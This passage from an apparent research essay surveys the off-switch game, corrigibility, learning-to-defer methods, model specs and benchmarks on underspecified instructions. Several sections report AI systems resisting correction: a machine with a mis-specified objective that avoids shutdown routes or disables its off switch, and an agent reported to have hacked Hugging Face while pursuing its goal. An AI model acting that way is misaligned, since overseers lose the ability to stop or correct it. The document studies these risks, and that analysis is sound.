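This is more than 1, the value of acting, as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent, so the person can be wrong quite often and still be worth asking. But the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. If it is 95 per cent sure, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so deferring is better only if the person errs less than about 9.5 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain, it gains nothing from asking, and any chance of human error makes asking worse than acting.

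Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is

σ²r − |μ|c,

where r is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty increases the advantage only if r is positive, meaning that the person tends to allow better actions more often. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what to do and the child's choice would say little about whether the car is driving safely.

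Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is less confident than the evidence warrants asks more often but produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The model also leaves out the delay and staff time that asking takes. In the worked example, if these reduce the value by 6 per question, deferring to a perfect adviser is no better than acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the person is the robot's only source of information in this game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

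### People who make the same mistake repeatedly

With a single error rate e, both mistakes are equally likely, but people may be much more prone to one than the other. Let a be the chance that the person blocks a good action, and b the chance that the person allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth 7(1 − a) − 6b.

| Person | a | b | Correct decisions | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 0 | 0 | 100% | 7 |
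| Errs 30% of the time in both cases | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% | 3.1 |
| Allows everything | 0 | 1 | 70% | 1 |
| Blocks everything | 1 | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 | 0% | −6 |

Two of these people are right 70 per cent of the time, but deferring to one is worth 3.1, while deferring to the other adds nothing to what the robot would achieve alone. Extreme automation bias produces the person who allows everything. An officer who never receives allied warnings has the same effect as that person on politically damaging strikes, even with an excellent record on other targets. A machine that judges this officer by overall accuracy will overestimate the value of deferring on those strikes.

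Later work covers a wider range of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to the probability that the action is better than switching off and the probability that the person will act rationally. In its worked example, if an irrational person always chooses wrongly, the machine should defer when the person's chance of acting rationally is above 7/13, or about 54 per cent.

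*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of human error, that a robot facing an imperfect person will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. The table shows that uncertainty alone is not enough. The paper also assumes that the robot and the person start with the same probabilities and know that they do, which its conclusion describes as unlikely in practice.

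### A machine that is wrong about its objective

The argument for deferring also depends on the machine's probabilities being roughly right. A machine can be uncertain, as the theory requires, and still be too confident to defer when it should. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 0.7, but the machine estimates it at 0.99, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it acts, although acting is actually worth 1 and deferring 6.35.

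*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a worse case, in which the machine does not consider the true objective. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54. Since 2 and 54 are both more than 1, the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. It therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is larger than the 2 gained from the best outcome.

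Giving the person a shutdown command does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine learns from the command only whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, and neither value gives it a reason to stop. Carey then supposes that engineers hard-wire the machine to obey. The person can now recommend the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else, which earns 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can take a route on which the command is unavailable, it does.

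Rewarding the machine for shutting down does not solve this either. A large reward makes even a machine that works properly shut down. If the reward only compensates the machine for what it would lose, its behaviour depends on whether it gains or loses slightly by avoiding the switch. Carey also considers a trial period in which the machine obeys every order and tests whether it can predict the next one. A machine that cannot tell a good action from a bad one may pass this test and then choose the bad one every time.

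Carey objects that an off switch is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the machine having the right objective. To get obedience from uncertainty alone, designers would have to make the machine uncertain about everything that could matter, which is as hard as listing all those things in the first place. Carey recommends a small override module that engineers can check separately, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. A machine with such a module would obey even a person who always chooses wrongly, which in the worked example would turn an expected gain of 1 into a loss of 6.

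Recent work looks for other reasons for a machine to accept shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) acknowledges that the case for deference weakens if the human is irrational or the agent overconfident. It describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that does not rely on uncertainty. His agent would have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, so it would have no reason to resist shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown command as a message that the person sends along with their preferences. It requires the machine to be safe to turn off, to neither block nor trigger its own shutdown, and to remain useful the rest of the time.

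### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption but keeps a rational person and a shared goal. In its main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

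| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best plan, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational. If the two could share everything they know, they would run the code only when it matched the version, and the average would be 2.

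Garber and colleagues prove that if one side's information adds nothing to what the other side knows, the better-informed side can make every decision alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, a better-informed person can receive fewer questions, as a second example shows, although more would seem natural. The example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

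| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always ask, for an average payoff of 1. If the person sees the full version, always asking yields 7/6, because a person with version 1.0 refuses in case the code is B and so misses the +1 from code A. The assistant does better by running code A without asking and asking only about code B, which yields 4/3. This plan yields only 5/6 when the person sees just the first digit, because they can't tell 1.0 from 1.1 and refuse code B on both. Seeing the full version makes the person's answers about code B more useful, so the assistant does better to stop asking about code A.

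In other examples, giving the assistant less information makes it ask less often. Letting it send one additional message can also change the best plan from always asking to almost never asking. Restricting what the person may say can reduce how often the assistant asks, too.

More information never lowers the average payoff of a pair that coordinates perfectly, but it can lower the payoff if the person ignores what they could learn from the assistant's decision to ask. The assistant may then do better by keeping the person less informed, even though both want the same outcome.

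Less deferral is not necessarily a loss in these games, because the shared payoff rises. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may not capture everything the person values. In the coalition example, a plan that maximises military value may leave out the question that would have led the adviser to mention the partner's warning. They also leave open how often such cases arise in practice, and their model has only one round and applies no penalty for asking questions.

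### Learning from records when to defer

The off-switch game takes the person's reliability as given. *Learning to defer* estimates it from the person's past decisions. An older method, *rejection learning*, lets a model decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, when it is unsure. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argues that rejection learning ignores how accurate the person receiving the case is. For example, a model may be poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should make the prediction.

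Madras and colleagues train the model on the combined performance of model and person. Each training record contains the inputs, the true outcome and the person's decision. The training process minimises

Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss],

where s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides. The model therefore learns both to predict outcomes and to recognise the cases in which the person is likely to do better.

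*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the ideal rule for when all mistakes are equally bad. The model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on cases with the same inputs. The paper treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and proves that its training method leads to this rule given enough data and a flexible enough model. It also recommends learning to predict and to defer together, so that a simple model can concentrate on the cases the expert finds difficult instead of doing a mediocre job on all of them.

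Madras and colleagues tested their method on criminal justice and health records with simulated decision-makers. In one test, the simulated person had extra information but made random errors about younger defendants, and was less accurate overall than the model. The best combinations of person and model still beat either one alone. But the extra information in the criminal justice data was whether the defendant went on to reoffend violently, which is part of the outcome the model was predicting. No judge could know this in advance. The experiment therefore shows that the method can use a person's private information, but not that real judges have information this good.

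The deferral rule's main weakness is that it uses only the model's inputs. Suppose 1,000 proposed strikes look identical to a targeting system, but an ally has warned an officer about 20 of them. The system judges 900 strikes correctly but gets all 20 with warnings wrong. The officer judges 850 correctly, including those 20. Because the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the officer 85 per cent, the rule never defers. The best division of labour would give the officer the 20 strikes and get 920 right, but the system can't distinguish those 20 from the rest using its inputs.

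If the warnings mostly concerned one border region, the system could learn to defer there, because location is one of its inputs. It would not learn this if the training records predated the coalition, because they would contain no cases in which the officer's knowledge of allies mattered. And if the records define success as destroying the target, an officer who spared the headquarters to keep an ally would appear to have made a mistake, and the system would learn to defer to that officer less.

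Learning after deployment can correct some of this, depending on what the system observes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers systems that pay for each expert answer. In one version, the system always learns the outcome, so it can check its own prediction, but it sees the expert's answer only if it asks. A system that initially underestimates an expert may therefore rarely ask and never discover its mistake.

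*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that chooses between its own experience and the expert's, based on which should reveal more about the best action. It also proposes ways for the learner to infer when the expert is not worth trusting. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system chooses both an expert and a source of advice for that expert to read, so it could send a case to the officer with the political adviser's notes. But it has to choose the source before seeing its contents, and training does not show how an expert would have used a source that nobody consulted. An adviser with a warning therefore needs a way to stop a strike without waiting for the system to request their advice.

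## Tests on language models given incomplete instructions

The deferral methods above pass a whole case to a person. A language model can also ask for the one detail it lacks, or guess it and carry on. The companies that build these models publish documents describing which of these a model should do. Researchers have tested what models do when an instruction leaves something out.

### What OpenAI asks for

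OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, whose current version is dated 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models take increasingly consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, and that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own.

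The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's answer to this problem in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which compares the new version with the old one. The model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, such as the chance of regretting an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

In some of OpenAI's examples, the user leaves a preference unstated. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. In another example, a user has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If the user then asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check once and place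 the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask, because the instruction was plainly about something else.

In another example, a user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20 but doesn't mention a severe peanut allergy, which appears in an old confirmation email from a different restaurant. OpenAI wants the model to point out the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. Ordering without mentioning the allergy is a bad response. Adding the note without asking is also bad, because the model would be passing on health information that the user never gave it directly. Mowshowitz finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts, but he accepts the broader point. The model can catch this omission only because it can read the email, so it would not know about a warning that an ally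 gave to a political adviser in private.

OpenAI is stricter about authority. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes several cases in which the model acts on a user's behalf:

- Before it books a business trip to London, the model should propose limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It may not exceed them afterwards, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.
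- A user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.
- The model has permission to pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000. It should still stop if the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next.

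The last of these is a good test of judgement, because the written permission covers the payment and the user probably never thought about fraud. OpenAI added the rule about scope in September 2025, before the current document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare the model to a consultant with an agreed scope of work that sets out permitted actions, subgoals and costs.

At the same time, OpenAI added a rule about side effects, under which models should prefer reversible actions, cause little disruption, and disclose anything they cannot undo. Omitted goals usually suffer through side effects, so the rule gives them some protection even though nobody listed them. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the rule's rank so that users can override it, although Mowshowitz notes that this may change little in practice.

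An earlier version of the Spec, which OpenAI (2025) has since replaced, has the simplest example of what can go wrong. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. That version advised working out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and asking questions where appropriate. This is a sensible way to decide what to ask. In the coalition example, the model should ask about the ally, because the answer can reverse the ranking, but it need not ask about the colour of the headquarters.

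### What Anthropic asks for

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model Claude, emphasises judgement. It attributes most foreseeable failures to harmful values, limited knowledge (including of the context in which the model is working), or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. The first two causes roughly match omitted goals and missing information.

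Anthropic acknowledges that rules are predictable and transparent, make violations easier to identify, and make models harder to manipulate. But the people who write rules cannot anticipate every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly can defeat the rule's purpose. Anthropic therefore keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences or where judgement may not be robust enough, and otherwise prefers to explain its reasons. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models should be able to "generalize and apply broad principles" in new situations.

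The constitution asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks it to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. The person probably also wants to keep the same programming language, even if they didn't say so. Businesses that build products on Claude also leave gaps in their instructions. An airline might tell it not to discuss the weather. A new employee given that instruction would probably guess that the airline doesn't want staff to appear to predict delays, even though it may look like withholding useful information. Anthropic wants Claude to give instructions the same benefit of the doubt, but less as the potential for harm rises.

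Anthropic is very cautious about Claude acting on its own judgement against the wishes of the people it works for. Claude may see something suspicious without knowing the legitimate explanation for it, or whether other people already know. It often cannot check a claim, take time to think or consult a colleague, and someone may be deceiving it. Many copies of the model may also repeat the same mistake. For now, Anthropic therefore wants Claude to lean strongly towards conventional behaviour. If Claude has doubts, it should usually raise them, ask for clarification or decline to continue rather than do something more drastic. It should preferably do so before starting a task, since a half-finished job can do more harm than one that is completed or never started.

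Contextual judgement is least reliable when the context is missing. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by giving Claude additional guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Anthropic explains in its announcement of the constitution that these guidelines often contain knowledge Claude does not have by default.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reject literal obedience, want a model to ask questions when an instruction is truly ambiguous, and want it to stay within its authority. They differ mainly in method, with OpenAI relying on ranked instructions and worked examples and Anthropic on character and explanation. Mowshowitz thinks the latest Spec has widened this difference. OpenAI states in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model following this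 policy would weigh coalition unity because the commander probably cares about it, not because the model has its own view of the alliance.

Models can fall short of the aims these documents describe. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026).

### Gaps and conflicts in the documents

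The documents that tell models how to handle gaps in their instructions can also be incomplete. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues looked for gaps in these documents by generating more than 300,000 scenarios that each force a model to choose between two legitimate values it cannot fully satisfy at once. They gave the scenarios to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and measured how much the responses differed. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios.

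The method assumes that a clear document should lead models to behave similarly, so disagreement may indicate a defect in the text. Zhang and colleagues checked this with OpenAI's models and Spec. Frequent violations of the Spec were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios where models disagreed most. Some of the principles contradicted each other, and others were ambiguous or too coarse to distinguish a good response from a mediocre one. One common conflict arises when a request has both a legitimate use and a harmful one. The principle of assuming good intentions then conflicts with a safety rule, and the model doesn't know what the user intends to do, which would settle the matter.

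The method looks for scenarios where models disagree, so if all twelve models overlook the same consideration, the scenario will look unproblematic. The scenarios are also artificial, so the 70,000 cases do not show how often ordinary users run into a conflict. Both companies have since rewritten their documents, so some of the defects may no longer exist.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) treat the same problem as a legal one in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. Legal systems have two ways to keep judges from reading vague statutes very differently. Legislatures and agencies can rewrite an unclear rule, and judges can follow shared conventions of interpretation, known as canons. He and colleagues built a computational version of each. One procedure revises a rule until a panel of language models, acting as reasonable interpreters, disagrees less about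 how to apply it. The other keeps the rule's wording and tells the panel how to interpret it. On 5,000 scenarios drawn from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, both procedures made the panel's verdicts significantly more consistent.

Consistency helps people predict what a model will do, but a panel can agree on a bad reading. A court can also hear from the parties, who have an incentive to mention facts the statute's drafters did not consider, while a model applying a rule during a conversation usually gets only one side's account.

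Developers also test whether models comply with the documents. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes giving an automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, a model's response and the Spec. To check the scoring guide for each prompt, staff wrote responses, which people labelled compliant or noncompliant, and compared the grader's verdicts with those labels. This is a reasonable check that the grader understands the rules, but it cannot find a consideration missing from both the rules and the scoring guide.

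### Guessing what the user left out

Developers who build an application on a language model nearly always leave some requirements out of the prompt that describes the task. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected requirements a developer might have for an application, wrote prompts that included some and omitted others, and checked whether the output still met the omitted ones.

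Models met an unstated requirement 41.1 per cent of the time, which supports the view that a language model supplies its own equivalent of the implied terms in a contract. But when the developer changed the model or reworded the prompt, performance on unstated requirements was twice as likely to get worse as performance on stated ones, and accuracy sometimes dropped by more than 20 per cent. A developer whose application already does the right thing in tests therefore still has a reason to write the requirement down.

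Writing everything down did not work reliably either, because models have a limited ability to follow many instructions at once and the instructions can compete with each other. Yang and colleagues did better by selecting which requirements to state, which improved performance by 4.8 per cent on average over other ways of optimising a prompt. Contracts also leave some gaps where filling them would cost more than leaving them.

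The 41.1 per cent figure is an average over requirements that the researchers could list. A model probably does best with conventions that appear constantly in its training text, such as explaining jargon to a beginner. It does worse with a preference peculiar to one organisation, and it can do little about one that the organisation has never written down.

### Knowing when to ask

A model that cannot guess a missing detail can ask for it, if it notices that the detail is missing. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on programming tasks in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*. They used a language model to remove important details from the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check the solution. Each model worked under three conditions: with the full description, with the shortened one and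 no chance to ask questions, and with the shortened one and a simulated user who had read the original and could answer questions. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V2.

Asking the user questions improved models' performance on the shortened descriptions by up to 74 per cent compared with working alone. By default, however, models tended to start work without asking, and they struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones. Including complete descriptions in the test is important because a model that always asked questions would never miss a gap, but its users would soon stop reading them.

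*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether a model can find the right question to ask, separately from whether it notices that information is missing. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model has to pick from a list the question that would supply it. For example, a problem might ask how many apples remain after a sale and give the number sold but not the original number. The benchmark includes school mathematics, logical deduction, and planning problems in which part of the starting position is unknown.

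Leading models did well on the mathematics problems but chose the right question to ask only 40 to 50 per cent of the time in logic and planning. They sometimes chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts. On planning problems, they also tended not to answer "not sure" when they could. So a model's skill at solving problems, which most benchmarks measure, is not a good guide to whether it will notice that it lacks information it needs. A model that writes an excellent operational plan from a full briefing may still miss a gap in a partial one.

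Information can also arrive late. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summarising, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39 per cent lower than when the models received everything at once.

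When Laban and colleagues split instructions into pieces but sent all the pieces in a single message, models did about 95 per cent as well as with the original instructions, so the splitting itself caused little of the loss. Performance fell further when the pieces arrived over several turns, mostly because the models became less consistent. Across repeated attempts at each task, a model's good runs were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, making assumptions about the missing details, and then to build on that first answer after the user had contradicted it. Repeating the earlier pieces in later turns recovered only part of the loss.

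These results bear directly on the idea that a person can correct a system as they go along. Suppose a planning assistant recommends the headquarters, and an hour later the political adviser mentions the partner's warning. The assistant now has that fact, but the conversation already contains a draft plan built around the headquarters. The results suggest that the commander would do better to start a new conversation with all the facts in one message than to add the warning to the old one.

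### When the user does not know what matters

The simulated users in these experiments know the missing detail and provide it when asked. Real users are less helpful. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where patients know their symptoms but often do not know which ones are important.

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of 5,000 medical conversations. Doctors who have practised in 60 countries, 262 in total, wrote 48,562 criteria for scoring the responses. One group of items tests context-seeking, or recognising that key information is missing and asking for it. For example, a person might ask what dose to take without mentioning their age or other medicines. Another group tests responses under uncertainty, and separates uncertainty that more information could resolve from uncertainty that would remain whatever the patient replied. This distinction is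 useful for any advisory system because asking a question wastes time in the second case.

OpenAI's o3 scored 60 per cent overall, compared with 32 per cent for the company's older GPT-4o, so progress was rapid. Context-seeking was one of the weaker areas for the models tested. Each item ends after one response from the model, so a model can earn credit for asking a good question, but the test doesn't check whether a patient would have understood it or answered accurately.

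In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public in Britain to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever method they would normally use at home. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors and had to decide what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

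| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had the medical knowledge, as their performance when tested alone shows, but much of it was lost in the conversation. Participants often gave only part of the scenario, and the models did not always ask for the rest. In other cases, the model mentioned the right condition among several, but the participant did not pick it out.

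The participants were acting out a written scenario, so they may have described the symptoms less carefully than someone in pain would. But they also had all the relevant facts written in front of them, which a real patient does not. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the simulations did not predict the failures seen with real people. This result should lower confidence in the encouraging part of the software experiment, where a simulated user had the full description and answered whatever the model asked.

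Like the patient, an officer consulting a targeting assistant may know about the partner's warning but not mention it, because the question on the screen is about fuel depots. A good assistant would ask whether any ally has objected, as a good doctor asks about other medicines, but it would need to know to ask this.

### Which findings still hold

None of these experiments used a model released in 2026, and several of the models tested have since been withdrawn. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and o3 in August, according to its release notes. The scores should not be read as estimates of what current systems can do. Models have improved quickly at programming and long chains of reasoning, so the scores of 40 to 50 per cent on logic and planning questions are probably out of date. Developers have also trained models to ask questions and show their plans. OpenAI's GPT-5.4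 Thinking, released in March 2026, can present a plan before it answers so that the user can redirect it midway. This gives users a chance to notice a wrong assumption, although no measurement accompanies the claim.

Other findings depend less on the particular model. Yang and colleagues found that unstated requirements are the first to go unmet when a developer switches models, which now happens often. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations moved automatically to newer models. Users who had relied on behavior they never asked for had no reason to expect it from the new model. The medical result also depends heavily on people, who have not become better at knowing which symptoms matter. A model that asks better questions could reduce the problem, but only another trial can show whether current models do so with real patients.

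Better inference does not guarantee that a model will stay within its authority. OpenAI has disclosed that an autonomous AI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. CNA presents this as an example of how advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing their assigned goals. An agent might do this because it misunderstands its limits, in which case clearer instructions might help. But it might also understand its limits and exceed them anyway, and clearer instructions would do little to prevent that. Greater capability could make the problem worse, because a more capable model can find more ways to complete a task, including more that nobody thought to forbid.

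### The case that models will supply the context themselves

Many of the failures above look temporary, and there is a serious argument that missing context will largely stop being a problem as models improve, partly because they already know so much. Training data that includes a large share of recorded history covers more coalitions, including how they broke up, than any political adviser has read about. The 2025 models that met two-fifths of unstated requirements did so without special effort by anyone, and later models should do better.

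Most of the information missing from a prompt is available elsewhere, and a model that can search files, email and past conversations can often find it, as in the case of the peanut allergy. The older experiments withheld a detail and gave the model nowhere to look. An office can remove much of that limitation by connecting the model to its records. A fair test would also compare the model with a person in the same position. A newly posted officer who has not heard about the partner's warning will not guess it either, and may know much less about the region.

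A model can act sensibly without knowing a relevant fact, as long as it recognises that such a fact might exist. In the coalition example, the headquarters has a military value of 90 and the depot 70. Suppose that the principal would give up 40 points to avoid splitting the coalition. If p is the model's estimate of the chance that striking the headquarters would split it, striking without asking is worth 90 − 40p on average. If the model asks first and gets a correct answer, it can choose the depot if striking the headquarters would split the coalition and the headquarters otherwise, which is worth 90 − 20p on average.

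| p | Strike headquarters without asking | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78 | 84 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 86 | 88 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 0.4 |

A model that has read how important the town is to the partner's public might put p at 0.3. Even without having seen the warning, it has a good reason to ask, and the right answer prevents the split.

This is a strong argument, and it probably holds for many ordinary omissions. But it combines several abilities that improve for different reasons. Inferring what people usually want depends on patterns in text and past behaviour, and models have plenty of both. Asking when unsure depends on how developers train the model and how well it estimates its own uncertainty, and the experiments suggest that asking has lagged behind problem-solving skill. Training cannot give a model a fact that nobody has supplied. The model has to get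 that fact from a person or a record, and even an intelligent question will not help if the only person who knows the answer is not in the conversation.

The bottom row of the table shows where the argument fails. If no public information suggests that the town is sensitive, a well-informed model could reasonably set p at 0.02. Asking then gains 0.4 points, and if the delay and staff time for each question take away one point, the model is right not to ask. It will still split the coalition in one such case in fifty. The model has made no error of reasoning, so a more intelligent one would do the same. The outcome would change only if asking took less time or the adviser had a way to volunteer the warning.

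Access to more records helps with this less than it appears to. A government that learned its private remarks went into an ally's targeting software might stop making them. OpenAI's own rules on context also limit the benefit, since the model is supposed to keep information from one setting out of messages meant for another.

The calculation also doesn't establish how much the alliance is worth, because it takes the figure of 40 as given. The model could refer the decision to a person with the authority to weigh the alliance against the target. That person would then make the judgement, though the model would have been useful in identifying the need for one.

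### Omissions that nobody foresaw

In every benchmark described here, a researcher starts with a complete description, removes a detail, and scores the model on whether it guesses the detail, asks for it or makes do without it. This is the only practical way to get a definite score, because someone has to know the right answer. As a result, the benchmarks cover only missing details that a researcher recognised as relevant and could put into words.

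A benchmark built from the coalition example would give a model a targeting brief with the ally's warning removed and check whether the model asks about allies. If a new model asks every time, the designers learn that it asks about allies when it reads a targeting brief, but not whether it would ask about peace talks that a neutral country is quietly arranging in the same town, since they did not think of those either. Adding peace talks to the next edition would fix that omission and leave the others. A developer who trained a model on the first edition might even have taught it that allies are the thing to check.

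A high score is therefore informative only to the extent that unforeseen omissions resemble the ones the test's designers foresaw. They probably do in ordinary software problems, because programmers forget to mention the same few things, such as which version they are using, and thousands of past cases show what these are. Political decisions have fewer precedents, and the missing consideration may be one that nobody has encountered before.

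Researchers could test models on past decisions that went wrong for reasons recognised only afterwards, giving a model exactly the information the decision-makers had at the time and seeing what it asks. The model must not have read about the outcome, which restricts the choice to recent or unpublished cases. People who know what was overlooked should not write the prompt, because they may hint at it unintentionally. The test set should also include decisions that went well, so that a model gets no credit for raising a long list of worries about every case. The test would still miss omissions that never came to light, for example because an offended ally said nothing.

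## Experiments with people who see what the algorithm cannot

An AI system that lacks a fact can still be useful if the person reading its advice has that fact and knows what to do with it. Psychologists were comparing human judgement with formulas long before AI systems gave advice. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with formulas for predicting the same outcomes, such as whether a patient would recover. The formulas were generally at least as accurate as the clinicians.

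"Statistical" here describes how evidence is combined, whatever its source. Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) give the example of a clinician who believes a client may be suicidal, rates that impression on a numerical scale, and lets a formula combine the rating with other data. A person can therefore supply information that no instrument records, and the formula can determine how much weight it gets.

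Meehl also described a case in which the clinician should overrule the formula. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula does not take into account. A broken leg is easy to verify and nearly always keeps people at home. However, according to the encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl*, he argued that mental health professionals rarely have such good evidence, and so can rarely justify disregarding a valid formula.

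Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl put the objection more strongly in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). Clinicians who are free to overrule a formula seem to see too many "broken-leg" exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. If a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, a clinician who reverses ten at random will, on average, make eight correct predictions wrong and two wrong ones right. To break even, the clinician has to choose ten predictions of which half are wrong, although only one in five is wrong overall.

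Later reviews supported Meehl. William Grove and colleagues (2000) compared clinicians' judgment with statistical formulas across 136 studies and found the formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Clinicians often did as well as the formula, but they did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl put the share at "not more than 5 percent" in a later preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Aegisdottir and colleagues reviewed 67 studies and found a 13 per cent advantage for statistical methods in the most rigorous ones.

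Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, where one might expect them to notice things a formula misses. But few of these studies set out to give the clinician a decisive fact that the formula lacked, such as a broken leg. They are better evidence about how people weigh information than about what happens when someone knows such a fact. More recent experiments deliberately vary what people know.

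### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and an AI system's predictions, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three.

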